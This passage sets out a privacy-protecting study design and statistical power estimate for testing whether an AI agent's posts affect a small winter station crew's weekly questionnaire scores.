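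Hana could scan the paper answers and send them in sealed files to a researcher back home who has no say over anyone's job. The researcher would keep the answers, and the agent would have no access to them. Once a month, the crew would see its overall trend, without separate averages for French and English speakers, and decide what to do about it. Anyone could stop taking part at any time without giving a reason, and the researcher would record only that the data were missing.

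With eight silent weeks and eight ordinary ones, the comparison would reliably detect only large effects. If the crew's average score normally varies by about 0.4 points from week to week, the agent's posts would have to shift it by roughly 0.6 points on a five-point scale to be reliably detected. The comparison couldn't detect a slow effect over the whole winter, because there is no other crew to compare this one with. The best addition would be several more stations that answer the same four questions every week, with agents assigned to some of them at random.
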